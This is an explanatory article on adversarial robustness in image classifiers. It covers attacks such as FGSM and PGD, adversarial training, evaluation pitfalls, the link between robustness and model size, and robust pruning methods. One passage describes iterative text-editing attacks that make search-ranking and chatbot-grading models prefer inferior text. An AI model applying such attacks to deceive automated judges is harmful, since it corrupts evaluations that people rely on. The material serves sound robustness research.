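# Model size, training cost and input adaptation as further goals in adversarially robust machine learning

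## What is adversarial robustness, and why do defences have other goals?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone has deliberately altered its inputs to cause errors. An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong because of a small, deliberate change, kept within a stated limit. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers judge a defence first by how many pictures the network still classifies correctly under attack. They also care how large the robust network is, how much computation it takes to train, and whether it can adapt its protection or its computation to each input. Improving one of these often makes another worse.

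The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reprint the pair.

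Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average size m, and an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by εmn. This change grows with n even though each input still changes by only a tiny amount, and n is very large for a photograph.

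### The threat model

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that no experiment could properly contradict a claim that lacks one. The attacker may want any error or a particular one. A malware author, for example, needs a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for the reverse. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and how its defence works, while a black-box attacker lacks the weights and may only be able to send inputs and observe the outputs. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), most tests assume a white-box attacker because this allows the strongest attacks. The assumption is also prudent because a defender can rarely count on keeping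 the method secret.

The perturbation size, ε, limits how much an attacker may change the input. For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel value separately (the ℓ∞ norm), so at ε = 8/255 an attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini and his co-authors concede that this threat model is "highly limited" and matches real threats imperfectly, but they argue that a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too.

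Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given ε. Robust accuracy depends heavily on ε. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), one mid-sized network, a ResNet-18, had 92.08% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its robust accuracy was 86.44% at ε = 1/255, 66.69% at 4/255 and 43.45% at 8/255.

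### Adversarial training and the attacks it uses

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the current network afresh at each step and trains it on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put its aim in one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

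Here x is an input, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. The loss L grows as the network's output gets further from y. The change to the input is δ, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, here every δ with no entry larger than ε in magnitude. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change that gives the highest loss while the weights are fixed. The expectation E averages this worst-case loss over the data distribution D. The outer minimum represents the trainer, who chooses the weights to make that average as low as possible.

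If the whole expression were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. But for a large network, the inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so training uses an attack to approximate it. The choice of attack largely determines how much computation training takes.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced along with the panda, is the cheap choice:

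$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry and changes every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no allowed change could raise it more. In a real network the loss is nonlinear, so a single large step can miss changes that would raise it further.

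Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. PGD-k means PGD with k steps. Mądry and his co-authors trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD-7 at ε = 8/255, starting each attack from a random point within the limit. The network had 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy varied by about ten points depending on the attack, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

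### Why robust accuracy is easy to overstate

An attack can only give an upper bound on robustness, because an image that withstands it may still be misclassified under a better attack. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues, 2024) notes this limit for PGD.

The gap becomes very large under gradient masking, where the gradients are a poor guide for the attack and the model looks more robust than it is. Overconfidence alone can cause this. Multiplying all of a network's final scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it makes the usual loss so flat around correctly classified inputs that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divided a published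 defence's scores by a constant, which left its decisions unchanged, and PGD began to succeed.

Masking used to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD showed no sign of masking. The signs they list are results that should not occur with a sound attack, such as one-step attacks doing better than multi-step ones, or black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones. An attack with no limit on ε should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the attack is at fault.

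Croce and Hein's answer to the problem was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that shrinks its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same method with a different loss, one that does not change when someone rescales the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients at all.

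An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 published networks and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 defence had 93.52% accuracy on clean inputs, 89.48% under the first attack and 0% under all four together. A PGD-trained network from Mądry's group lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

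AutoAttack has since become the reference test, according to *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024). Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. A defence with an unusual design still needs testing with an attack adapted to that design, which Carlini and colleagues regard as the most important part of any evaluation.

### The tension between clean and robust accuracy

Making a network robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. The architecture that reached 87.3% in the PGD experiment above could reach 95.2% with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this gap for 186 robust networks from a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the robust networks' clean accuracy averaged 7.59 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture. The gap is 7.92 points when only exact matches are included, so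 the loose matches do not explain it. The most robust network in this setting had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some data the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. It constructs a two-class problem in which one strong feature agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features each carry a little information about the label. The average of the weak features gives the label almost perfectly. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has to follow the weak features in most of the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong.

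The attacker exploits that reliance. A small ε barely affects the strong feature but can shift every weak feature to the values typical of the other class. The altered input is then indistinguishable from one of the 5% of the other class's inputs whose strong feature is wrong, and the classifier gets it wrong. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 and a clean error of 1%, this bound is 19%. A classifier that ignores the weak features has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

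*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the boundary between two classes for an allowed change to push them across. The paper's training method, TRADES, has one loss term for clean accuracy and another that pushes the boundary away from the data, so the trainer can choose how to balance accuracy against robustness.

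The proof by Tsipras and colleagues applies to data they designed, so it doesn't show how much of the gap on real photographs is unavoidable. In their experiments with very little training data, adversarial training even raised clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that additional unlabelled data also eases the conflict. Any method that makes a robust network smaller or reduces the computation it needs can therefore lower its clean accuracy, its accuracy under attack, or both.

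### Who needs small, cheap or adaptive defences

Small networks matter most to people who build for devices with little memory or power. *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists embedded systems, phones and internet-connected appliances. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of biometric checks on a mobile device, where an attacker has an obvious motive and the hardware is limited. Robust networks also tend to need more capacity than ordinary ones, which makes them harder to fit on such devices.

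Training time matters to anyone who lacks the computing power to run a multi-step attack on every batch of training data. On a single graphics card, Thorsteinsson and colleagues needed about 118 minutes for full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but only about 14 minutes for a short round of adversarial training on a network that had already had ordinary training. If they compressed that network first, the round took about 10 minutes. The images were small and the training schedule was short, and in the main experiments even the CIFAR-10 networks given full adversarial training had at most 20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The times are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how much training a strong defence requires.

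The case for adapting to the input is that inputs differ in how easily an attacker can change their classification. In the ResNet-18 results above, a change of 1/255 was enough to turn a correct classification into a wrong one for about 6% of the test images, while 43% were still classified correctly at 8/255. Adversarial training with a single ε applies the same limit to every image. An ordinary network also does the same amount of computation for easy and hard images. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, instead trained multi-exit networks, which have several output layers and can stop at an early one if its prediction is confident enough. They reported using over 30% less computation per prediction.

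### Six costs under one word

Papers on all of these methods promise "efficiency", a word that can refer to at least six quantities.

| Measure | What it counts | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The weights in the network | Storing the model or sending it to a device |
| FLOPs per prediction | Floating-point operations for one input | Energy use and, roughly, speed |
| Latency | Time from input to answer on particular hardware | Uses that need a prompt answer |
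| Training FLOPs | All arithmetic during training, attacks included | Comparing methods across different hardware |
| Training time | Hours on particular hardware | The trainer's budget and schedule |
| Peak memory | The most memory in use at any moment | Whether the job fits on the hardware at all |

These measures can change independently. One of the networks Gui and colleagues compressed, a ResNet-34, has 21 million parameters and takes up about 85 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter. Quantisation to 8 bits would cut the storage to roughly a quarter without changing the parameter count. They also note that removing some of a network's intermediate values, rather than its weights, may speed up predictions without making the model smaller. In *Triple Wins*, the additional output layers add some parameters, yet the average FLOPs per prediction on handwritten digits fell by 34.30%, although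 an input that goes through to the last output layer saves no computation. Adversarial training increases the computation needed for training but not for each prediction.

A method can also improve one measure by making another worse. Sehwag and colleagues shrank robust CIFAR-10 networks tenfold and kept, on average, 92.5% of their original robust accuracy under PGD. They removed weights in 40 rounds and retrained for five passes through the data after each round, which added 200 passes to the original training. They also had to run a multi-step attack throughout to keep the networks robust. A phone maker that trains a network once and installs it on millions of devices may readily accept the extra training, but the method doesn't help a group that barely had enough computing power for the original training.

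## Why do robust networks tend to be large?

The usual explanation for the size of robust networks is geometric. An ordinary classifier only has to put each picture on the right side of the boundary between classes, while a robust classifier has to do the same for every allowed altered version of that picture. Under the ℓ∞ limit, these versions fill a box that extends ε from the picture in each dimension. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the difference with two groups of points that a straight line can separate. The line cuts through some of the boxes around the points, and only a much more winding boundary avoids them all. A network needs more capacity to draw that boundary, meaning that its weights must be able to express a wider range of functions. Researchers usually raise capacity by making the layers wider or adding more of them.

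The extra capacity needed depends on ε. If the classes are far apart compared with ε, the line that separates the points may also separate the boxes around them. We therefore can't tell from geometry alone whether real images require a larger network.

### Early experiments with small networks

Mądry and his co-authors tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They started with a network whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training but gave the same answer for every picture when trained against PGD. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read these results as showing that robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

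Even without adversarial training, larger networks withstood one-step attacks slightly better, but this gain may not hold against stronger attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted simple gradient-based attacks better, apparently because their gradients were smaller, but were more vulnerable to a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner.

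In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained networks of several widths from scratch. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent.

| Relative width | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35 | 10.00 | 34.40 |
| 2 | 11.35 | 33.29 | 42.45 |
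| 4 | 91.38 | 36.30 | 44.99 |
| 8 | 93.51 | 37.67 | 47.28 |
| 16 | 94.65 | 38.65 | 49.31 |

In the MNIST test set, 11.35% of the digits are 1s, so a network that always predicts "1" gets exactly that score. With ordinary training, the same smallest network had 98.25% clean accuracy. Above the point of collapse, each doubling brings a smaller gain, and the ResNet gained eight points from the first doubling but two from the last.

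The smallest MNIST network can represent a robust classifier, but training it from random weights didn't find one. Ye and colleagues showed this by training a network four times as wide and removing filters during adversarial training until it was as small as the one that had failed. The pruned network had 96.22% clean accuracy and 89.41% robust accuracy. They also tried seven ways of choosing the small network's initial weights, with different optimisers and ten runs each. Almost every run got stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. The few that succeeded produced networks much less accurate than the pruned one.

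*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that small networks often have robust solutions that adversarial training at a constant ε misses. It recommends starting with a small ε and raising it gradually. Robust networks therefore need to be large partly to make training succeed, not only to represent the decision boundary, which is why researchers often train a large robust network and then prune it.

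### Tasks that simple classifiers cannot solve robustly

Nakkiran (2019) proved in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* that the capacity argument holds for at least some tasks. In one of them, the label is +1 or −1, and each of n inputs independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The "simple" classifiers are linear, meaning they multiply each input by a weight, add the results and take the sign.

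Adding up all the inputs with equal weights gives almost perfect clean accuracy when n is large, because the inputs' slight leanings towards the label accumulate. But an attacker with ε = 1/2 can shift the sum by n/2, far more than the accumulated leaning. Nakkiran shows that the error of every linear classifier under attack stays above a fixed constant, however large n is. A slightly more complex classifier first rounds each input to the nearer of +1 and −1, then sums the results. The rounding undoes the attack completely, so this classifier is as accurate under attack as the plain sum is on clean inputs.

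Linear classifiers also face a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on this task. One that uses a single input is wrong 49% of the time, with or without the attack. Using more inputs improves its clean accuracy but gives the attacker more to exploit. Only the simple classifiers face this trade-off on Nakkiran's data, whereas Tsipras and colleagues designed data on which every classifier faces a similar one.

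In the other task, the gap in complexity is very large. The input contains n random bits, and the label is a function g of those bits that no program can guess noticeably better than chance unless it runs for a time exponential in n. The input also contains a value equal to ε times the label. An ordinary classifier can read the label from that value and never err. An attacker can erase the value with a change of size ε, so a robust classifier has to compute g.

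These proofs are only weak evidence about photographs. Rounding adds hardly any parameters, so the linear example doesn't show that a robust network must be much larger. Nakkiran concedes that a function as hard as g is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests a milder version in which g is too hard only for networks of a given size. Nakkiran also lists rival explanations for why robust classifiers are hard to train: they may need more training data, or finding them may take more computation even when the data are sufficient.

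### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem gives an actual number of parameters. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f), which is the largest possible ratio of the change in the output to the change in the input. If the constant is small, a small change to the input can't move the output far. The theorem considers n training examples with d input values each, and a family of functions with p parameters. It assumes that

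- the parameters are not extremely large (at most polynomial in n and d), and small changes to them change the function only slightly;
- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them, or they come from a mixture of such distributions;
- the labels contain some noise, with variance σ², that nobody could predict from the inputs.

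Suppose that f fits the training data so closely that its mean squared error is below σ² by a margin η. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About n parameters are normally enough to fit n labels, but the Lipschitz constant of a model that size is at least of order √d, where d is the input dimension. The model family needs on the order of nd parameters to keep this constant from growing with d.

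The proof starts with a single function f whose Lipschitz constant is L. Suppose the labels are random and +1 and −1 are both common. Isoperimetry keeps f close to its average on almost all inputs, so f can't often be near +1 and also often near −1. The rarer of these two events has probability at most about exp(−d/L²), and the chance that f fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p bounded parameters contains roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

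Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million, well above the 200,000 to 3 million parameters at which robust training succeeded. But images don't vary freely in every pixel. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to the experimental range. For ImageNet, which has 14 million larger photographs, they assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of input values and estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

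This prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, though they doubt it suits their setting. With that estimate, nd is about 560 million, and large enough networks already existed.

The pruned MNIST network from Ye and colleagues' experiments also complicates the comparison, because it reaches 89.41% robust accuracy with only about 13,000 weights. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only functions that fit the training data below the noise level, and nobody knows exactly what that level is for handwritten digits. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a large network.

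The theorem's quantities also differ from those in the experiments. The theorem links training error to the function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, measured by Euclidean distance, whereas robust accuracy is measured on test images under small ℓ∞ changes. A function could be very steep far from any image and still classify the images robustly.

Later work shows how much the factor d depends on isoperimetry. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves the same bound for data with heavier tails, but only while the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For larger families the bound weakens and implies only that a smooth fit needs about n√d parameters. For MNIST at its full 784 dimensions, that would be under 2 million instead of 47 million. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry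 assumption. According to Peter, its bound for arbitrary data of limited range is of order √(n/p), which does not depend on d, so it does not imply that a smooth fit needs more parameters than an ordinary one.

The law also does not imply that a large network will be robust. Peter describes an analysis of random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. Bombari and colleagues (2023) found that, by their measure of sensitivity, these models are not robust no matter how many parameters they have.

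### Width, depth and design

Training can waste additional capacity. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured perturbation stability, the share of examples whose predicted answer, right or wrong, stays the same under every allowed change to the input. In the training method TRADES, a weight λ sets the balance between clean accuracy and stability. Researchers had often tuned λ on a small network and reused that value on a wide one.

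Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and tested them with PGD-20 at ε = 8/255:

| Width factor | Clean accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust accuracy, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

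At λ = 6, the widest network had the best clean accuracy but was slightly less robust than the middle one, because an attacker could change its answers more often. With a suitable λ for each network, the widest was the most robust, but it led the middle network by only 0.8 points with about four times as many weights. The higher λ had also lowered its clean accuracy to 82.21%.

They attribute the loss of stability to steeper slopes, and their measurements during training support this: wider networks had larger local Lipschitz constants. Their theorem is weaker evidence because it gives only an upper limit on the slope. The limit grows with the square root of the width, which allows wide networks to be steeper but doesn't prove that they are. These results are consistent with Bubeck and Sellke, whose theorem limits how smooth a small network can be but doesn't guarantee that training will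 make a large one smooth.

Tuning λ separately for the widest network took 192 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues cut this to 50 by tuning λ on a small network, then adjusting it automatically for the wide one to keep the two parts of the loss in the same ratio. Robust accuracy was almost unchanged, at 56.46%.

The arrangement of the layers can matter more than their total size. In 2023, Huang, Lu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, reported on more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks. For a given number of FLOPs per prediction, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. The best networks also had fewer and narrower layers in the last of their three stages. Huang and colleagues combined these proportions with a redesigned building block to make a family called RobustResNets, and compared it with standard wide networks on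 CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs per prediction | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion | 51.66% |
| Standard, WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion | 52.80% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 billion | 54.42% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 billion | 56.29% |

RobustResNet-A4 beat the largest standard network by 3.5 points with 55% of the parameters, though it needed slightly more arithmetic for each prediction. The smallest RobustResNet also beat the largest standard network, with a fourteenth of the parameters and about an eighth of the arithmetic. An unsuitable λ might explain part of the wide networks' poor results, since it lowered the score of Wu and colleagues' widest network by 2.25 points.

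Larger networks still did better within each family. Multiplying the parameters by seven or eight added 1.1 points to the standard networks and 1.9 points to the RobustResNets. The better design added more points than either increase in size.

### Size without adversarial training

Most networks in use have had no adversarial training, and for them the effect of size depends heavily on what counts as an attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack, fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models had usually been trained on more images too. When the researchers separated the two effects, a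 tenfold increase in parameters still accounted for a fall of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in training data accounted for less than half a point.

Zimmerli and colleagues changed colours and brightness at random, laid geometric patterns over the images, and used existing collections of blurred, noisy or artistic pictures. The changes could be large and plainly visible, but nobody searched for the change that would fool a particular model. Such a search can matter, because in the first of Nakkiran's tasks the equal-weight sum withstands random changes of size ε almost perfectly but fails when an attacker chooses them. The 13.4-point trend is therefore evidence about resistance to unusual images, and it may not hold under PGD or AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

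Even for these milder changes, size was only a rough guide. The fitted line predicts a success rate of about 30% for a model with 198 million parameters, but Swinv2-L, which is that size, had a rate of 16.8%. DINOv2-G, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on a carefully selected set of images, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. PaliGemma, the largest model in the study, did worse despite having more than twice as many parameters as DINOv2-G.

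According to Zimmerli and colleagues, Howe and colleagues (2025) found that larger language models were not consistently more robust either, although they benefited more from additional resources for defence. Such comparisons also depend on how much effort goes into the attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that rank search results or grade chatbot answers. Their attacks edited an irrelevant or inferior text until the model preferred it to a better one, testing 256 candidate edits at each step for up to 512 steps. A smaller search could make the models look misleadingly robust.

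## How can a network be pruned and stay robust?

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. A binary mask m records the choice: it has one entry per weight, 1 if the weight stays and 0 if it goes. For a network with p weights and a target sparsity s, the mask may contain at most k = p(1 − s) ones. Piras and colleagues describe robust pruning as the search for the mask with the lowest adversarial loss:

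$$m^{*}\in\underset{\|m\|_0\le k}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

The symbol ‖m‖₀ counts the ones in the mask, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its mask entry. The rest is the formula for adversarial training, except that the outer minimum ranges over masks instead of weights.

Gradient descent can't solve this directly because it makes small changes, and each mask entry must be either 0 or 1. Checking every mask is also infeasible. A layer with just 100 weights has about 17 trillion masks that keep ten of them, and evaluating each one would require attacking the whole training set. Researchers therefore look for a good mask rather than the best one. Most methods first train a large network adversarially, then prune it, and finally fine-tune it, which means training the remaining weights further to recover lost accuracy.

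### Removing the smallest weights

The simplest pruning rule is to remove the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues applied this rule to an adversarially trained VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and compared two kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 at ε = 8/255, which was 43.3% before pruning.

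| Weights removed | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 41.4% |
| 75% | 28.4% | 32.9% | 40.8% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 22.9% | 39.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gradually erased the network's robustness. Clean accuracy rose from 81.6% to 86.1% at 90% sparsity, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the loss. When the researchers removed 90% of the filters, rather than individual weights, robust accuracy was 0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning kept most of the robustness and lowered clean accuracy by about three points at 90% sparsity.

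Networks with proven robustness can lose it even faster. Sehwag and colleagues took a network and used a verification program to prove that, for 51% of the test images, no change of up to 2/255 would cause an error. Five passes of ordinary training, without any pruning, cut this share to 6.5%. They blame a conflict between the two training goals and report that the goals' gradients pointed in opposite directions for 52% of the weights. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated gradients would also disagree about half the time.

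In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) also found in the wider literature that compression can preserve robustness when the method takes it into account, but may reduce it otherwise.

Removing the smallest weights works poorly when few weights are to remain, even with adversarial fine-tuning. One likely reason is that adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero than ordinary ones, as Ye and colleagues found, so fewer can be removed without harm.

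### Treating sparsity as a constraint

Ye and colleagues responded by pushing unwanted weights towards zero during adversarial training, before removing them. Their method, robust ADMM, uses the alternating direction method of multipliers, a general technique for splitting a hard optimisation problem into easier ones. It keeps a sparse copy z of the weights θ and a running total u of the differences between the two. It then repeats three steps:

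1. Train θ on attacked images, with an extra penalty (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖² that pulls θ towards the sparse copy. The constant ρ sets the strength of the pull.
2. Set z to θ + u, then change all but its largest entries to zero. This gives the closest possible sparse copy.
3. Add θ − z to u.

Suppose a layer may keep two of its three weights, which are 0.9, −0.5 and 0.1. The sparse copy is then (0.9, −0.5, 0), and the penalty pulls the third weight towards zero. If the adversarial loss keeps that weight away from zero, the difference builds up in u and the pull gets stronger. The third entry of θ + u grows too, and may eventually exceed 0.5 in size and replace the second weight in the sparse copy. By the end of training, the weights outside the sparse copy should be so close to zero that removing them does little damage.

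The same procedure can remove whole filters if it ranks them by the sum of their squared weights. In either case, Ye and colleagues pruned every layer by the same proportion.

Gui and colleagues used ADMM with a more flexible constraint. Their method, ATMC, writes each layer's weight matrix as W = UV + C and limits the total number of non-zero entries in U, V and C across the network, so some layers can keep a larger share of their weights than others. The product UV can use few numbers to express a pattern that repeats across the matrix, and C can hold the exceptions. By default, U and V together have more entries than W, so the matrices save space only because most of their entries are zero. ATMC also quantises the network as it prunes, by limiting how many different values the non-zero entries may take.

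### Learning which weights matter

Robust ADMM still prunes weights by size in its final step. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead prunes by importance scores trained on the adversarial loss. It holds the trained weights fixed and gives each one a score. The network makes predictions using only the weights whose scores are largest in magnitude. Each training step updates every score, including those of unused weights, so a dropped weight can return. The cutoff between used and unused weights has no useful gradient, so the update ignores it. The choice of weights to keep is fixed after 20 passes through the data, and 100 passes of adversarial fine-tuning follow.

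The starting scores matter a great deal. HYDRA sets each score in proportion to the weight divided by the largest weight in its layer, so the search starts from the smallest-weights rule and improves on it. The next table compares the options for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50. The dense (unpruned) network had 51.9% robust accuracy. It was also trained on 500,000 additional images, so its results aren't comparable with those from 2019.

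| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |
| Smallest weights removed | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
| Learned scores, random start | 44.9% | 42.1% | 36.5% |
| HYDRA | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |

At 90% and 95% sparsity, learning the mask from random starting scores was worse than removing the smallest weights. Unlike that simple rule, HYDRA keeps some small weights while removing larger ones, though its final masks still exclude weights very close to zero.

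Starting from the same dense VGG-16, HYDRA reached 37.9% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity and robust ADMM reached 34.1%. HYDRA needed 220 passes through the data in total, while ADMM needed 300. The gap in robust accuracy was much larger on MobileNet-v2, an already compact network. HYDRA reached 26.4% there, while ADMM reached 10%, which is no better than guessing.

Choosing which weights to prune can apparently provide much of the robustness that adversarial training does. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 with ordinary training, which had 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and used adversarial examples to decide which half of its weights to remove. The pruned network had 43.5% robust accuracy, even though its remaining weights were unchanged.

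### Sharing the weights out among the layers

HYDRA removes the same proportion from every layer. At 99.9% sparsity, this leaves about two of the 1,728 weights in VGG-16's input layer, through which all information about the picture has to pass. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, made the proportions learnable as well. Their method, HARP, adjusts the scores and each layer's share together to minimise

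$$L_{\text{robust}}+\gamma\cdot\max\left(\frac{\text{weights kept}}{\text{weights allowed}}-1,\;0\right).$$

The second term penalises the network while it exceeds the target size and is zero otherwise. The method starts by giving every layer an equal share, usually larger than the target allows. The factor γ starts low, so the search favours robustness at first. It then rises in steps until the network is small enough. Each layer must keep at least a tenth of the average share, so that none is removed entirely.

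Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARP's two learned parts, the layers' shares and the scores, separately on VGG-16 with PGD-10. At 99% sparsity, learning only the shares gave 46.74% robust accuracy, learning only the scores gave 39.80%, and learning both gave 48.71%. At 99.9%, learning only the scores did better than learning only the shares (34.03% against 28.02%), and learning both gave 37.36%. HARP tended to keep more of the first and last layers and less of the middle ones.

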